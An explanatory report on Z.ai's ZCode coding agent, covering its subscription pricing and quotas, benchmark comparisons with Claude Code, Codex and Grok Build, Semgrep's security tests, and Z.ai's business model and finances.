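Input alone would cost up to $77 through the API without caching. If 95 percent of the input came from the cache and one token in 200 was output, the total would fall to about $19. The same number of tokens would cost just under $10 at PrimeIntellect's rates for GLM-5.4, mainly because of its low price for cached input.

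MCP Directory doesn't give the user's plan, but 27 percent of a week's fee in July was $1.12 on Lite, $4.49 on Pro or $9.97 on Max. Each plan was cheaper than paying Z.ai by the token, assuming that the user made good use of the other 73 percent of the week's allowance.

Under the current system, the same number of GLM-5.3 tokens would use about 11,400 credits at peak times, more than Lite's entire weekly allowance. On Pro, it would use 19 percent of the week's credits, worth about $3.50 of the fee, or half that off-peak. So the $18 plan is enough for many small jobs but not for regular, very long ones.

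### Why quotas run out sooner than people expect

MCP Directory reports similar complaints to the 27 percent one, from several users whose quotas ran down faster than the plan seemed to allow. It attributes this to long agent runs and the model's lengthy reasoning, which both use many tokens, but Z.ai's rules also made the plans look larger than they were.

In July, GLM-5.2 used three times as much quota at peak times as it did off-peak, so Lite's 80 prompts every five hours fell to about 27 on a weekday afternoon in China. VibeCodeHQ had warned about a similar multiplier for GLM-5 in March. The larger plans were also hard to judge, because Z.ai described them as multiples of Lite. In *Z.ai's GLM 5.2 is a great model, but is it good value?* on blog.kronis.dev, an independent developer complained that customers can learn almost nothing from "5x" about how many tokens they will get, and that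 Anthropic described its plans in the same way.

Credits make the charges easier to follow, but Z.ai's token estimates are optimistic for short jobs. They hold only if the rate of caching is high and about one token in 200 is output. The Gomoku game probably had a much larger share of output and less time to benefit from the cache. Without any caching, a Lite subscriber could make about 127 such games in a week at peak rates, using around 11 million tokens, whereas Z.ai's estimate for the same plan starts at 48 million.

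Users can make their quota last longer by saving non-urgent work for idle-time tasks and choosing a lower reasoning effort for simple edits. Copes suggests starting low and rerunning the task at a higher setting if the result isn't good enough, since users can't recover quota wasted on a small edit.

### Is ZCode available "at a fraction of the cost"?

The Decoder used that phrase in the headline of its launch report, comparing ZCode with Claude Code and Codex. For subscriptions, the claim would have been fair in March, when Lite cost half as much as Claude Pro, but it is much weaker now. The rival prices in this table come from HyScaler and MCP Directory and date from July, so they may have changed.

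| Subscription | Monthly price |
|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Pro | $10 |
| GLM Coding Plan Lite | $18 |
| Claude Pro, which includes Claude Code | About $20 |
| Cursor Pro | $20 |
| GLM Coding Plan Pro | $80 |
| Claude Max | $100 |
| GLM Coding Plan Max | $168 |

Lite costs about 10 percent less than Claude Pro or Cursor Pro, but $8 more than Copilot Pro. A yearly discount would bring Lite down to $12.60, still slightly more than Copilot Pro. Z.ai's top plan, Max, costs two-thirds more than the $100 version of Claude Max.

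These fees don't buy the same amount of work. HyScaler reports Z.ai's argument that its customers get more usable capacity because the allowance refills every few hours instead of once a month. This may well be true for somebody who uses the agent all day, but the five-hour refills are worth less under a weekly cap, since five full windows use up the week's credits. A fair comparison would need the number of tokens in each rival's plan and the number each product uses to finish the same job. There is good evidence that Lite is inexpensive, but without those figures there isn't good evidence that it gives more work per dollar than Claude Pro.

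API prices give the claim more support. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, citing Artificial Analysis, reports that GLM-5.2 costs as little as a quarter as much as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for similar capability. That was the most favorable figure in a June comparison, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. It also applies to developers who pay by the token, not to those on a $20 subscription.

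The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is relevant to Codex, but it doesn't show what a Codex subscriber pays for a finished task. There isn't enough price evidence to say whether ZCode is cheaper than Google's Antigravity.

ZCode also competes with cheaper Chinese plans. Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud service, charges 40 yuan a month for an entry-level plan that includes GLM-5.3, about a third of what Z.ai charges in China for Lite. The two companies measure use differently, Volcano Engine in requests and Z.ai in credits, so the cheaper plan may allow less use.

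Many people would pay for ZCode on top of another coding agent. Copes likes the $18 plan for second opinions but wouldn't replace his main coding agent with it. If that agent costs $20 a month, he would pay $38 a month for both.

### Price per token and cost per finished task

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. Z.ai charged the same per token for GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.2 wrote so much more in the Artificial Analysis tests that its output cost 19 cents per task, compared with 11 cents for GLM-5.1.

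GLM-5.3 looks more economical than Claude Opus 4.8 in a test by Z.ai. At high effort, GLM-5.3 completed 31.4 percent of the tasks and used about 50,000 output tokens per task, according to Copes. Opus completed 29.5 percent and used about 120,000. That works out to roughly 159,000 output tokens per completed task for GLM-5.3 and 407,000 for Opus. Even at the same price per token, Opus's output would cost about two and a half times as much per completed task.

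This is the strongest measured evidence that GLM is cheaper, but the company that sells GLM ran the test on its own benchmark. The figures also omit input tokens, which make up most of the tokens an agent uses. An agent that writes little but repeatedly reads the same large files could still cost a lot to run.

Failed attempts can also change which agent is cheaper. Suppose a cheap agent charges 50 cents per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, while an expensive one charges $1.50 and succeeds three-quarters of the time. Each costs $2 per success on average, but the cheap agent leaves the programmer with far more bad code to find and reject. An hour of a professional's time spent on that work can cost more than a month's subscription to Lite.

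In a trial by the data company Snowflake, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly tied across 103 tasks after three attempts, The Decoder reports. That is impressive for GLM-5.2, the cheaper model, but it doesn't establish that both were equally likely to succeed on the first attempt. Someone who has to pay for and check every attempt would want to know the first-attempt success rates before choosing the lower price.

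In a test by Semgrep, a security company, GLM-5.2 found vulnerabilities of one type for about $0.17 each and scored higher than Claude Code, according to MCP Directory. Semgrep cautioned that this was a single run on one dataset. Finding a flaw is also a different job from fixing it without breaking anything else, so the figure is weak evidence of what ordinary programming would cost.

Programmers can use the free trial to measure ZCode's cost on their own projects. They could give ZCode and their current agent the same five or six ordinary tasks, then compare the tokens used, the number of attempts and the time spent correcting the results. Running each task more than once would make the comparison more reliable, since an agent can succeed by luck.

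## How does ZCode compare with Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Copilot and Antigravity?

ZCode suits people who want to hand work to an agent in a desktop window and review the result. Claude Code has more mature extensions, and other tools also have several of the features that looked distinctive in ZCode in July. Z.ai says its GLM models complete more tasks in ZCode than in Claude Code, but the difference it reports is small and no outside tester has confirmed it. Programmers can run GLM in either application, so they don't need ZCode to use the model.

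### The rivals in December 2026

Anthropic's Claude Code is primarily a terminal program, but MCP Directory also lists versions for VS Code, JetBrains editors, the desktop and the web. Programmers can combine hooks, let subagents start further subagents several levels deep, and build the harness into their own software with Anthropic's Agent SDK. Claude Code offers more than ZCode to a company that wants to run an agent inside its automated testing system.

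OpenAI's Codex comes as a terminal tool and an app. It had a goal command before ZCode did, and it runs commands in a sandbox by default.

Cursor has changed the most since July. News reports already described Cursor as SpaceX's property when ZCode launched, but SpaceX completed the purchase on August 14, at a valuation of $60 billion, according to 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026). SpaceX's AI unit retired the Cursor name on November 30. Faisal (2026), in *Cursor Is Now Grok Build*, explains that SpaceX already had a terminal tool called Grok Build. The Cursor desktop application now shares that name, and the terminal tool has switched to Cursor's harness, which Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, credits with making Cursor popular.

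SpaceX also rewrote the application and says the new one is three to ten times faster. The biggest change is the Agents Window, where users manage their agents. It no longer depends on the internals of VS Code, the Microsoft editor on which Cursor was built, and SpaceX says it can handle dozens or hundreds of agents at once. The window, which is in open beta, brings the former Cursor closer to ZCode's layout, but users can still edit by hand in the old code editor. Running hundreds of agents also produces a lot of code to check, and Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, calls verification the biggest bottleneck.

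The purchase put Cursor's choice of models at risk. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on August 28, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12. It said that, given its experience with Elon Musk's companies, it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models remain available for now, with no new end date.

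ZCode is less exposed to this kind of dispute. Its users connect their own OpenAI or Anthropic accounts, so Z.ai doesn't need a contract to resell those companies' models. A provider could still block an application it dislikes.

GitHub Copilot had about 20 million users in July, 4.7 million of them paying, according to Techzine. It began in 2021 by suggesting the next lines of code inside an editor, and GitHub has since added agents. Copilot still makes the most sense for people who want to write much of the code themselves. Google's Antigravity, introduced in November 2025, was closer to ZCode from the start because it had a separate view for managing agents. But it also included a full code editor, which ZCode lacks.

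### Features side by side

The table covers the four products with the clearest recent information. A dash means it is unclear whether the product currently supports phones.

| | ZCode | Claude Code | Codex | Grok Build (formerly Cursor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Desktop application without a traditional code editor | Terminal tool, with editor, desktop and web versions | Terminal tool and app | Desktop application with a code editor, and a terminal tool |
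| Models | GLM, and other companies' models through the user's own accounts | Claude; GLM through Z.ai's compatible service | OpenAI's; GLM through Z.ai's compatible service | Grok, Anthropic's, Google's and open-weight models; OpenAI's for now |
| Long tasks | Goal Mode, scripted workflows, scheduled and idle-time tasks | `/goal`, nested subagents | `/goal` with a token budget | Many agents in parallel |
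| Extensions | Skills, plugins, hooks, MCP | Skills, plugins, hooks, MCP, Agent SDK | MCP | Editor extensions; import of Claude Code settings |
| Phone | Mirrored desktop session; bots in chat apps | Remote Control | – | – |

Published comparisons of these products, even recent ones, are often wrong. Dragos says he checked his table against official documentation on November 12. The table lists Claude Code as having no plugin marketplace, even though he writes in his review that ZCode users can install plugins from Claude Code's marketplace. It also lists no phone control for Claude Code, but Anthropic introduced that feature on February 25, according to MCP Directory. His "no" for phone control in Cursor is therefore weak evidence.

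ZCode and Claude Code both let users continue a desktop session from a phone. ZCode supports WeChat and Feishu, which are popular in China, while MCP Directory associates Claude Code more with Telegram and Discord. Z.ai has promised Discord support, but Dragos found that it hadn't arrived by early November. ZCode allows one phone connection per session, and users can only view the work and send text from the phone.

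ZCode also differs from Claude Code and Cursor in that Z.ai has published the code for ZCode's harness. Dragos says the license is Apache 2.0, which lets programmers modify and redistribute the code. Amplifying.ai, a site that tracks coding agents, lists ZCode as proprietary with no public repository, but that entry is probably out of date, since TechNode also reported the publication in September. The site also lists terminal and cloud versions of ZCode, but reviewers concentrate on the desktop application.

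Whether a tool has a code editor will matter more to most people than any single row in the table. People who like to change a line and immediately see the effect will find ZCode awkward, but those who mainly describe tasks and read the resulting changes won't miss much.

### Running GLM in Claude Code, and Claude in ZCode

Claude Code can keep its harness and use a GLM model instead of Claude, because Z.ai runs a service that accepts requests in the format Claude Code normally sends to Anthropic. To switch, the user changes Claude Code's settings to include the address of Z.ai's service and a key from the GLM Coding Plan.

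*A deep dive into ZCode* gives a fuller configuration. Z.ai offers a small helper program for the setup, or the user can edit Claude Code's settings file. Copes gives the small background jobs to GLM-5.3-Flash. Copes also raises the request time limit to 50 minutes, because GLM-5.3 can reason for a long time at high effort. If the address is wrong, Claude Code may report an insufficient balance even though the subscription is active. The `/status` command shows which address and model Claude Code is using.

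The Coding Plan also works with Codex, through a different address. ZCode can just as easily use other companies' models, since it accepts an Anthropic key or any service that follows OpenAI's or Anthropic's format. ZCode doesn't pick up settings from the terminal, so a programmer who has configured Claude Code for GLM has to set up ZCode separately.

These options make four combinations possible: GLM in ZCode, GLM in Claude Code, Claude in ZCode and Claude in Claude Code. Most articles titled "ZCode vs Claude Code" compare GLM in ZCode with Claude in Claude Code, so both the model and the harness differ. If Claude Code does better, that could be because Claude is a stronger model. A tester has to use the same model in both harnesses to learn anything about the harness.

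ZCode pairs GLM-5.4 with GLM-5.3-Flash subagents by default, so a tester who set every model in Claude Code to GLM-5.4 would give Claude Code stronger subagents. A fair comparison also needs the same reasoning effort, context limit and time limit in both tools, and several attempts at each task.

### Z.ai's comparison of the two harnesses

Z.ai has published one result comparing GLM-5.2's performance in ZCode and Claude Code. On August 11, it reported that the model's overall pass rate on Z.ai Code Bench, the company's in-house benchmark, was 2.39% higher in ZCode, according to 东方财富网's *智谱ZCode用户突破100万，四项新功能上线* (2026). Z.ai said the advantage was concentrated in complex tasks that involve several files and stages and end with an acceptance check.

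The news report doesn't give the number of tasks or attempts, and the Chinese wording leaves it unclear whether 2.39% means percentage points or a relative increase. Z.ai describes GLM-5.3 as 50 percent better than GLM-5.2 on Code Bench, and Copes gives GLM-5.3's score at maximum effort as 34.5 percent, so GLM-5.2 probably scored around 23 percent. ZCode therefore completed about two more tasks in every hundred if the figure means percentage points, or about one more in every two hundred if it means a relative increase.

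Chance could produce either difference in a small test. With a pass rate near 23 percent and independent attempts, each harness would need about 2,400 attempts before a difference of 2.39 percentage points was statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. Using the same tasks in both harnesses would reduce that number somewhat. The smaller difference would require tens of thousands of attempts per harness. Z.ai may have run enough attempts, but there is no way to tell without the count.

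Z.ai wrote the benchmark, chose its tasks, and develops both the model and one of the two harnesses, ZCode. It may have adjusted ZCode while watching the Code Bench scores, in which case ZCode would do a little better there than on unfamiliar work. If ZCode's whole advantage comes from complex tasks, users with simple ones have no reason to expect any improvement.

Three days later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The footnotes in *GLM-5.3* list Claude Code as the harness for eight of the 16 benchmarks, including both versions of Terminal-Bench, and don't mention ZCode. A widely used harness makes scores easier to compare and reproduce, so this choice doesn't imply that Z.ai considers Claude Code better. But someone who chooses ZCode because of those scores is relying on results from a different application.

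GLM-5.3 also ran in Claude Code for its best outside result, second place on FrontierSWE. KrASIA reports that its average rank was 4.50, compared with 2.88 for Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.3 evidently works well in Claude Code, so a large advantage for ZCode seems less likely.

### Semgrep's security test

*We have Mythos at Home* (June 22, 2026), by the security company Semgrep, compared several models at finding one type of access-control flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR). People sometimes cite the test as evidence that ZCode beats Claude Code, but it didn't include ZCode. Suppose a website shows a customer's record at an address ending in 1041. If any logged-in customer can change the number to 1042 and read somebody else's record, the site has an IDOR. Such flaws are difficult to find automatically because the code is missing a check rather than containing a dangerous command.

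Semgrep used real open-source applications with known flaws and gave the models the same instructions. It ranked them by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) with recall (the share of real flaws that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that reports only one flaw, correctly, has perfect precision but a low F1 if the application has twenty.

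Semgrep ran GLM-5.2 in a simple harness built with Pydantic AI, a general toolkit for making agents, and ran the Claude models through Claude Code's developer kit. It also tested two models in its own harness, which first lists the places where an application accepts requests and then directs the model to them. In August, Semgrep repeated the test with newer models, as its follow-up article on GLM-5.3 describes.

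| Model | Harness in June | F1 in June | F1 in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Semgrep's own | 61% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Semgrep's own | 53% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | Pydantic AI | 39% | 26.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 37% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8/4.7 | Claude Code | 28% | 23.6% (4.8); 36.4% (4.7) |
| GPT-5.5 | Probably Codex | 20% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 23.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 65.6% |

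GLM-5.2 scored 39 percent. Claude Code scored 28 percent with the newer Opus models and 37 percent with the older Opus 4.6. Semgrep's text also gives Claude Code's score as 32 percent, which matches neither figure but is close to their average.

Semgrep tested GLM-5.2 and Claude Code with the same prompt but, by its own account, in different harnesses. That contradicts its conclusion that GLM-5.2 had beaten Claude Code under "the same minimal prompt and harness". The lead could have come from GLM-5.2, the Pydantic AI harness or luck.

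Luck now looks like a large part of GLM-5.2's original lead on Semgrep's benchmark. Semgrep had warned in June that the result came from "one task, one dataset, one run". In August, GLM-5.2 scored 12 points lower on the same benchmark, a drop larger than that lead. It still finished slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 but well behind Opus 4.7. Semgrep doesn't name the harnesses for the August run, so a change of harness may also have contributed to the drop. GLM-5.3 scored below GLM-5.2, and Semgrep planned repeated trials to find out whether that difference was more than noise.

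Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?*, a July audit of the benchmark, helps explain the variation. In repeated scans of one repository with 27 known flaws, GLM-5.2 found 14 percent of them in an average scan but 22 percent across all scans combined, because it found somewhat different flaws each time. With so few found per scan, one or two more can change the score considerably.

The June results are more informative about harnesses in general. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53 percent in Semgrep's harness and about 28 percent in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 61 percent in Semgrep's harness and 20 percent without it, though Semgrep wasn't certain that the lower score came from Codex. Semgrep sells the product that did best, but there is a believable explanation for these big differences, which is that its harness does part of the search before the model starts.

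That kind of gain doesn't apply to the choice between ZCode and Claude Code, because both are general-purpose harnesses and neither comes with a list of places where a particular flaw is likely to be. A better model can also overtake a specialized harness. In August, Claude Opus 5 scored 65.6 percent with only the guided prompt, higher than any combination in June.

### Other evidence that the harness matters

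Several other security tests support the same conclusion. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models trailed Claude Opus on harder programs but that a good harness closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus across the board, while GLM-5, which has the same base model, did not, so the results also show how much later training can change a model's performance in the same harness. Endor Labs' *Claude Fable 5, take two* reports that the same Claude model got a very different result in a different harness.

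SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* describes an audit of two codebases with four models. A well-structured process improved every model, even Gemma 4, a small Google model with about 3.8 billion active parameters. The improvement was large enough to make the differences between the models secondary. Together the models reported 53 categories of vulnerability, but only two categories appeared in all four models' reports. SRLabs hadn't confirmed that every category contained a real flaw, and it tested Gemma on only one codebase.

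These testers were all looking for security flaws, where a harness can help by dividing a large codebase into smaller pieces. Adding a feature to a website depends more on understanding what the owner wants. A good harness still helps by running the tests and returning clear error messages, but ZCode, Claude Code and Codex all do that. Z.ai's figure of 2.39% suggests that two such harnesses otherwise differ only modestly, at least when averaged over many tasks.

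A programmer with a Coding Plan can run a small comparison by taking ten finished changes from a project's history, returning the code to its state before each one, and asking GLM-5.3 to make the change in each harness. The programmer can then check the results with the tests the team wrote after the original changes, provided the agent can't see them. Ten tasks are too few to detect a difference of two percentage points, but they would reveal a harness that regularly gets stuck or needs constant attention, which most people would care about more.

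### What reviewers found

Copes asked ZCode for advice on a post in his website's repository and found the application fast and the workflow clear. But he missed having custom subagents, because he divides larger jobs among specialized agents, and he wouldn't move critical work to such a young product. His trial is better evidence about the interface than about how well ZCode programs.

Dragos is more enthusiastic. He says he stays on ZCode for Goal Mode, mainly because he no longer has to type "continue" every few minutes. He recommends Cursor for editing code with AI suggestions and ZCode for describing a task and walking away. His review contains referral links, and it explains features and suggests goals rather than following a real project to the end. He does mention drawbacks, including fewer plugins than Cursor and a lot to learn at the start.

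*ZCode vs Claude Code: The better coding agent in 2026* is a July review by Composio, which sells tool connections for agents. The reviewer prefers ZCode's application, calls Anthropic's desktop version buggy, and gives ZCode the advantage on price, but favors Claude Code for its model and extensions. The reviewer would keep Claude Code as the main harness and send cheap, high-volume work to GLM-5.2.

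Users' comments are similarly divided. InfiniteSkate, the Reddit user who praised ZCode for working on goals all day, added that Claude sessions needed constant watching and repair. InfiniteSkate was comparing GLM in ZCode with Claude in another harness, so the improvement could come from the model or the harness. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, budsniffer952 wrote that GLM-5.2 was by no measure as good as Claude Opus. This complaint is about the model, so a ZCode user could address it by connecting a Claude account.

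MCP Directory also reports that GLM-5.2 sometimes reasons in Chinese even when its summaries are in English. This doesn't affect the finished code, but people who follow an agent's reasoning to catch mistakes early would have to read Chinese or wait for the summary. The behavior comes from the model, so using GLM-5.2 in Claude Code instead probably wouldn't prevent it.

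## Why does Z.ai give the application away, and has it won users?

Z.ai gives ZCode away because it makes its money from the model, and people who work in ZCode are more likely to buy GLM from Z.ai than from another host. The application quickly attracted interest, and Z.ai counted two million users by mid-September. But the company hasn't disclosed how many of them pay or still use ZCode, and little of the work done with it has been publicly documented.

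### Making money from a model anyone can host

Once Z.ai releases a model under the MIT licence, any company with enough chips can sell access to it, but only Z.ai has to recover the cost of developing it. Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan (about $317 million) on research and development in the first half of 2026, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). A host such as Doubleword, which charges a third less than Z.ai for GLM-5.2, mainly has to pay for its servers.

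According to 李 (2026), in *智谱分析师交流会*, Z.ai told analysts that in June, after GLM-5.2 came out, it could handle only about 10 percent of requests for the model and that other hosts served most of the rest. Z.ai was short of chips, so many of those customers may have gone elsewhere because they had to. Even so, other companies were earning money from most of the demand for Z.ai's best model.

Z.ai can sell a new model before it gives the weights away. Coding Plan subscribers got GLM-5.2 three days before everyone else could download it (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), and the head start for GLM-5.4 is already longer. Z.ai has also begun to charge the biggest hosts. 李 reports that cloud companies with more than $10 billion in revenue need a security review and a commercial licence to offer Z.ai's most advanced models, and that several have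 agreed to share their revenue from GLM. GLM-5.2's MIT licence has no such condition, so hosts can keep selling that model without paying Z.ai.

For individual programmers, Z.ai's main product is the Coding Plan, and ZCode leads people to it. The free trial starts new users on GLM with a Z.ai account, which they can then use to subscribe. Z.ai comes close to telling investors that this is why the application is free, but it doesn't say so plainly, so the link is partly an inference. In its formula for the business, commercial value equals the upper limit of a model's intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens people consume. An agent that works for hours consumes far more tokens than a chatbot that answers one question. In its results for 2025, Knowledge Atlas (2026), as Z.ai was then officially called, already credited programming and agents with the growth in paid use.

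In its interim results, Z.ai also describes moving from selling models to selling single requests, then subscriptions, and finally completed tasks. Selling completed tasks requires a harness as well as a model. Securities Times' *智谱ZCode用户突破100万 推动复杂任务自主交付* (2026) describes Z.ai's strategy as combining a foundation model, a harness, and a subscription.

### Why the quota bonus favored ZCode

The Coding Plan costs the same in ZCode and Claude Code, but Z.ai gives subscribers 1.5 times the quota in ZCode. MCP Directory calls the bonus "a deliberate nudge" and suggests that Z.ai wanted control over the prompts, the tool loop and the skills, which it lacked when people ran GLM in other companies' harnesses. This is an outsider's interpretation, but a sensible one. The bonus may also help Z.ai keep users, since someone using GLM in Claude Code can return to Claude by changing a couple of settings,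 while ZCode stays on GLM unless the user chooses to leave it.

ZCode may also be cheaper for Z.ai to serve. In August the company claimed that better caching in ZCode increased the Coding Plan's effective quota by about 30 percent, according to Securities Times. Better caching saves computing power, which matters because Z.ai is short of chips, and Z.ai can't tune Anthropic's harness in the same way.

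Training data is another possible motive. Z.ai tells investors that it collects records of agents' work through "the developer ecosystem", among other sources, then filters them and uses them in training. It doesn't mention ZCode in that passage. In September it said it had never trained on the code involved in the upload dispute.

Z.ai has since pushed its own application less. On November 23 it made GLM-5.4 available in ZCode and in the rival tools Trae, WorkBuddy and Qoder, Yicai reports. In September it opened a store on Tmall, a large Chinese shopping site, to sell a plan that works in more than 20 tools. Industry analysts quoted by Ma think the store is meant to reach more paying customers and build recurring revenue. This suggests that Z.ai cares more about selling subscriptions than about which tool people use.

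Z.ai still favors ZCode somewhat, though. Caijing's *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波* (2026) reports that developers who tried the open-source version in September found it didn't qualify for the discounts or free tokens that come with Z.ai's own build.

### A good month to look for foreign customers

ZCode's international launch came two and a half weeks after GLM-5.2, while programmers were still talking about the model. Some called the model's release another "DeepSeek moment", after the shock in early 2025 when DeepSeek's cheap models made investors doubt that leading AI required enormous budgets. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, quotes Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, who had used GLM-5.2 "all day" and thought it the first open model good enough for daily work. ZCode gave people who read such praise for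 the model an easy way to try it and buy access from Z.ai.

Restricted access to American models made this more attractive. Anthropic shelved Claude Fable 5 the day before GLM-5.2 appeared, to comply with a US government order that blocked foreign users. A programmer in Europe or Brazil could see that a government decision might remove a tool overnight. Downloaded weights offer good protection against that risk, but a Z.ai subscription offers less because the customer still depends on a foreign company, in this case one under Chinese law.

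### Claude Code's hidden tracking of Chinese users

Anthropic was also dealing with the discovery that Claude Code had been secretly sending details such as a user's time zone and domains, in a way that targeted people in China, where the company restricts the use of its products. Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'* (2026) reports that Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer, confirmed the code was an experiment. He said it was meant to stop unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation, or training one model on another's answers, and promised that the next day's release would remove it.

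Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train smaller models, and in late June it also accused Alibaba of distilling Claude. There were also reports of resellers offering access to Claude at 90 percent off through proxy networks. This explains why Anthropic wanted to know where its users were, but not why it hid the tracking from them. Programmers give an agent so much access that any hidden behavior is hard to excuse.

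China's National Vulnerability Database then warned that Claude Code contained "security backdoor vulnerabilities" and could send information about a user's location and identity to remote servers without consent. It told people to uninstall the program or update it. The warning covered versions released between April and June, whereas Shihipar said the experiment began in June. "Backdoor" seems too strong, because the word usually means a hidden way into a computer and the reports described covert tracking. Tom's Hardware points out that the warning was also a little odd, because the government hadn't approved Claude Code for public use in China.

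Both the discovery and the warning helped Z.ai, especially in China, where programmers now had a domestic alternative to a tool that neither government wanted them to use. Shen had already said Z.ai was taking advantage of developers' frustration with Anthropic. The advantage didn't last long, as a developer found in September that ZCode had been trying to upload much more data than a time zone.

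### Will cheap open models destroy the leaders' profits?

The release of GLM-5.2 also set off an argument about the AI industry. Alderson's *GLM 5.2 and the coming AI margin collapse (part 1)* argues that investors misread DeepSeek in 2025, when they sold Nvidia shares because DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million training its V3 model. Training is a fixed cost that a company pays once, before it has any customers. Alderson thinks the leading labs face a greater danger afterward, when many hosts sell a capable open model cheaply.

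Suppose a lab charges $5 for work that costs it $1 in computing, and the other $4 helps pay for its next model. If an open model does the work almost as well, hosting companies will compete to sell access to it, and the price may fall to $1.50. The lab then has to cut its own price or lose customers, and either way it has less money for training.

This depends on customers being able to move. Alderson calls the switching costs "incredibly low", according to NeuronFeed, since moving an existing program to another host takes only a new address and a new key. He also expects serving to get cheaper, and cites an analysis by a company called Wafer that found GLM-5.2 cost 2.75 times less per token on AMD's chips than on Nvidia's Blackwell systems. He accepts that worries about data will deter some companies, particularly with a supplier in China, though they can use another host or run the model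 themselves.

MCP Directory quotes the most popular reply on Hacker News, from a user called fny. The cost of computing has collapsed since cloud services began, fny wrote, yet the big cloud companies "still have fat margins". Free office programs haven't displaced Google's and Microsoft's either.

The comparison with the cloud is useful but not very close. A company that leaves a cloud provider may have to move years of data and rewrite software that relies on the provider's services, while changing the model behind a coding agent can take a minute. The office programs are a better example, because people pay for familiar tools, shared files and colleagues who use the same thing. A harness can create similar habits as it accumulates a team's skills, standing instructions and scheduled tasks, which gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai a good reason to have their own. ZCode creates less attachment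 than it could, because it reads skills written for Claude Code and accepts other companies' models.

Customers may also pay more for a better model if it saves them from checking failed attempts, and the best Claude model still has a large lead over GLM on the hardest tests. The leading laboratories will therefore probably lose routine work to open models sooner than difficult work.

Competition doesn't appear to have driven prices down so far. By the end of August, Z.ai's average API price had risen about 101 percent since the start of the year, while the number of tokens its platform processed had increased more than 40 times. But chips were scarce during those months, and hosts that can't serve any more customers have little reason to cut their prices, so Alderson's argument won't be properly tested until capacity catches up with demand.

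That test may be harder for Z.ai than for Anthropic, because a customer who leaves Z.ai can still buy GLM-5.2 from another company, while one who leaves Anthropic has to switch models.

### Z.ai's shortage of chips

GLM-5, released in February, increased demand for Z.ai's models tenfold and used up the company's spare computing capacity within about a week, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*. The company halted sales of the Coding Plan for a time, then limited them to 500 places a day. It raised the efficiency of its existing chips to about 2.3 times the earlier level, but demand grew faster. Unrestricted sales resumed only in late July and early August.

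Z.ai launched ZCode abroad in July, while it was still rationing the subscription ZCode was meant to sell. The limit may have applied mainly in China, since the launch page advertised the plans to foreign customers, but the timing still suited publicity better than taking on subscribers.

李 reports that sales rose more than fifteenfold once the plan was fully open. There was clearly a lot of demand for GLM, but the figure is weak evidence of demand for ZCode in particular. The increase is measured against a period of rationing, and GLM-5.3 came out within weeks of the reopening.

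To buy more computing power, Z.ai raised about 31.4 billion Hong Kong dollars ($4 billion) by selling new shares in July and another $5 billion in shares and debt in September. It added more than 50,000 Chinese AI chips in August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu’s API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026). Management told analysts in September that computing power was no longer the main limit on short-term growth, but the company still lists its reliance on other firms for computing power among its principal risks.

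### Rising prices and continuing losses

Z.ai responded to the shortage partly by charging more. CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026) reports that it raised prices by 30 percent in February and dropped its discount for first-time buyers. Its API prices rose by about 83 percent in the first quarter, yet API calls still grew by about 400 percent. By July its subscriptions abroad cost nearly as much as Claude Code's, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：智谱ARR达到10亿美元，半年增长15倍* (2026). Customers evidently valued GLM enough to pay, but each increase makes it harder to sell ZCode as the cheap option.

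The company is losing a lot of money, but its revenue in the first half of 2026 was five times what it had been a year earlier.

| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan |
| Revenue from the open platform and API | 29 million yuan | 825 million yuan |
| Gross margin on the open platform and API | −0.4% | 24.6% |
| Research and development | 1,595 million yuan | 2,131 million yuan |
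| Loss for the period | 2,358 million yuan | 2,072 million yuan |

The open platform and API had a gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) of 203 million yuan, less than a tenth of what Z.ai spent on research. With gross profit at the same share of revenue, that business would have needed about $2.6 billion of revenue a year, more than ten times what it had, to pay for the research alone.

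Z.ai could plausibly reach that target at its present rate of growth. It told analysts that its annual recurring revenue had reached $1.8 billion in early September, and it raised its year-end forecast from $2.4 billion to $3 billion. Annual recurring revenue extends the current rate of sales over twelve months, so it can be much higher than what a company has earned. 李 cautions that Z.ai's forecast refers to annualized orders rather than accounting revenue. Research spending will probably rise too.

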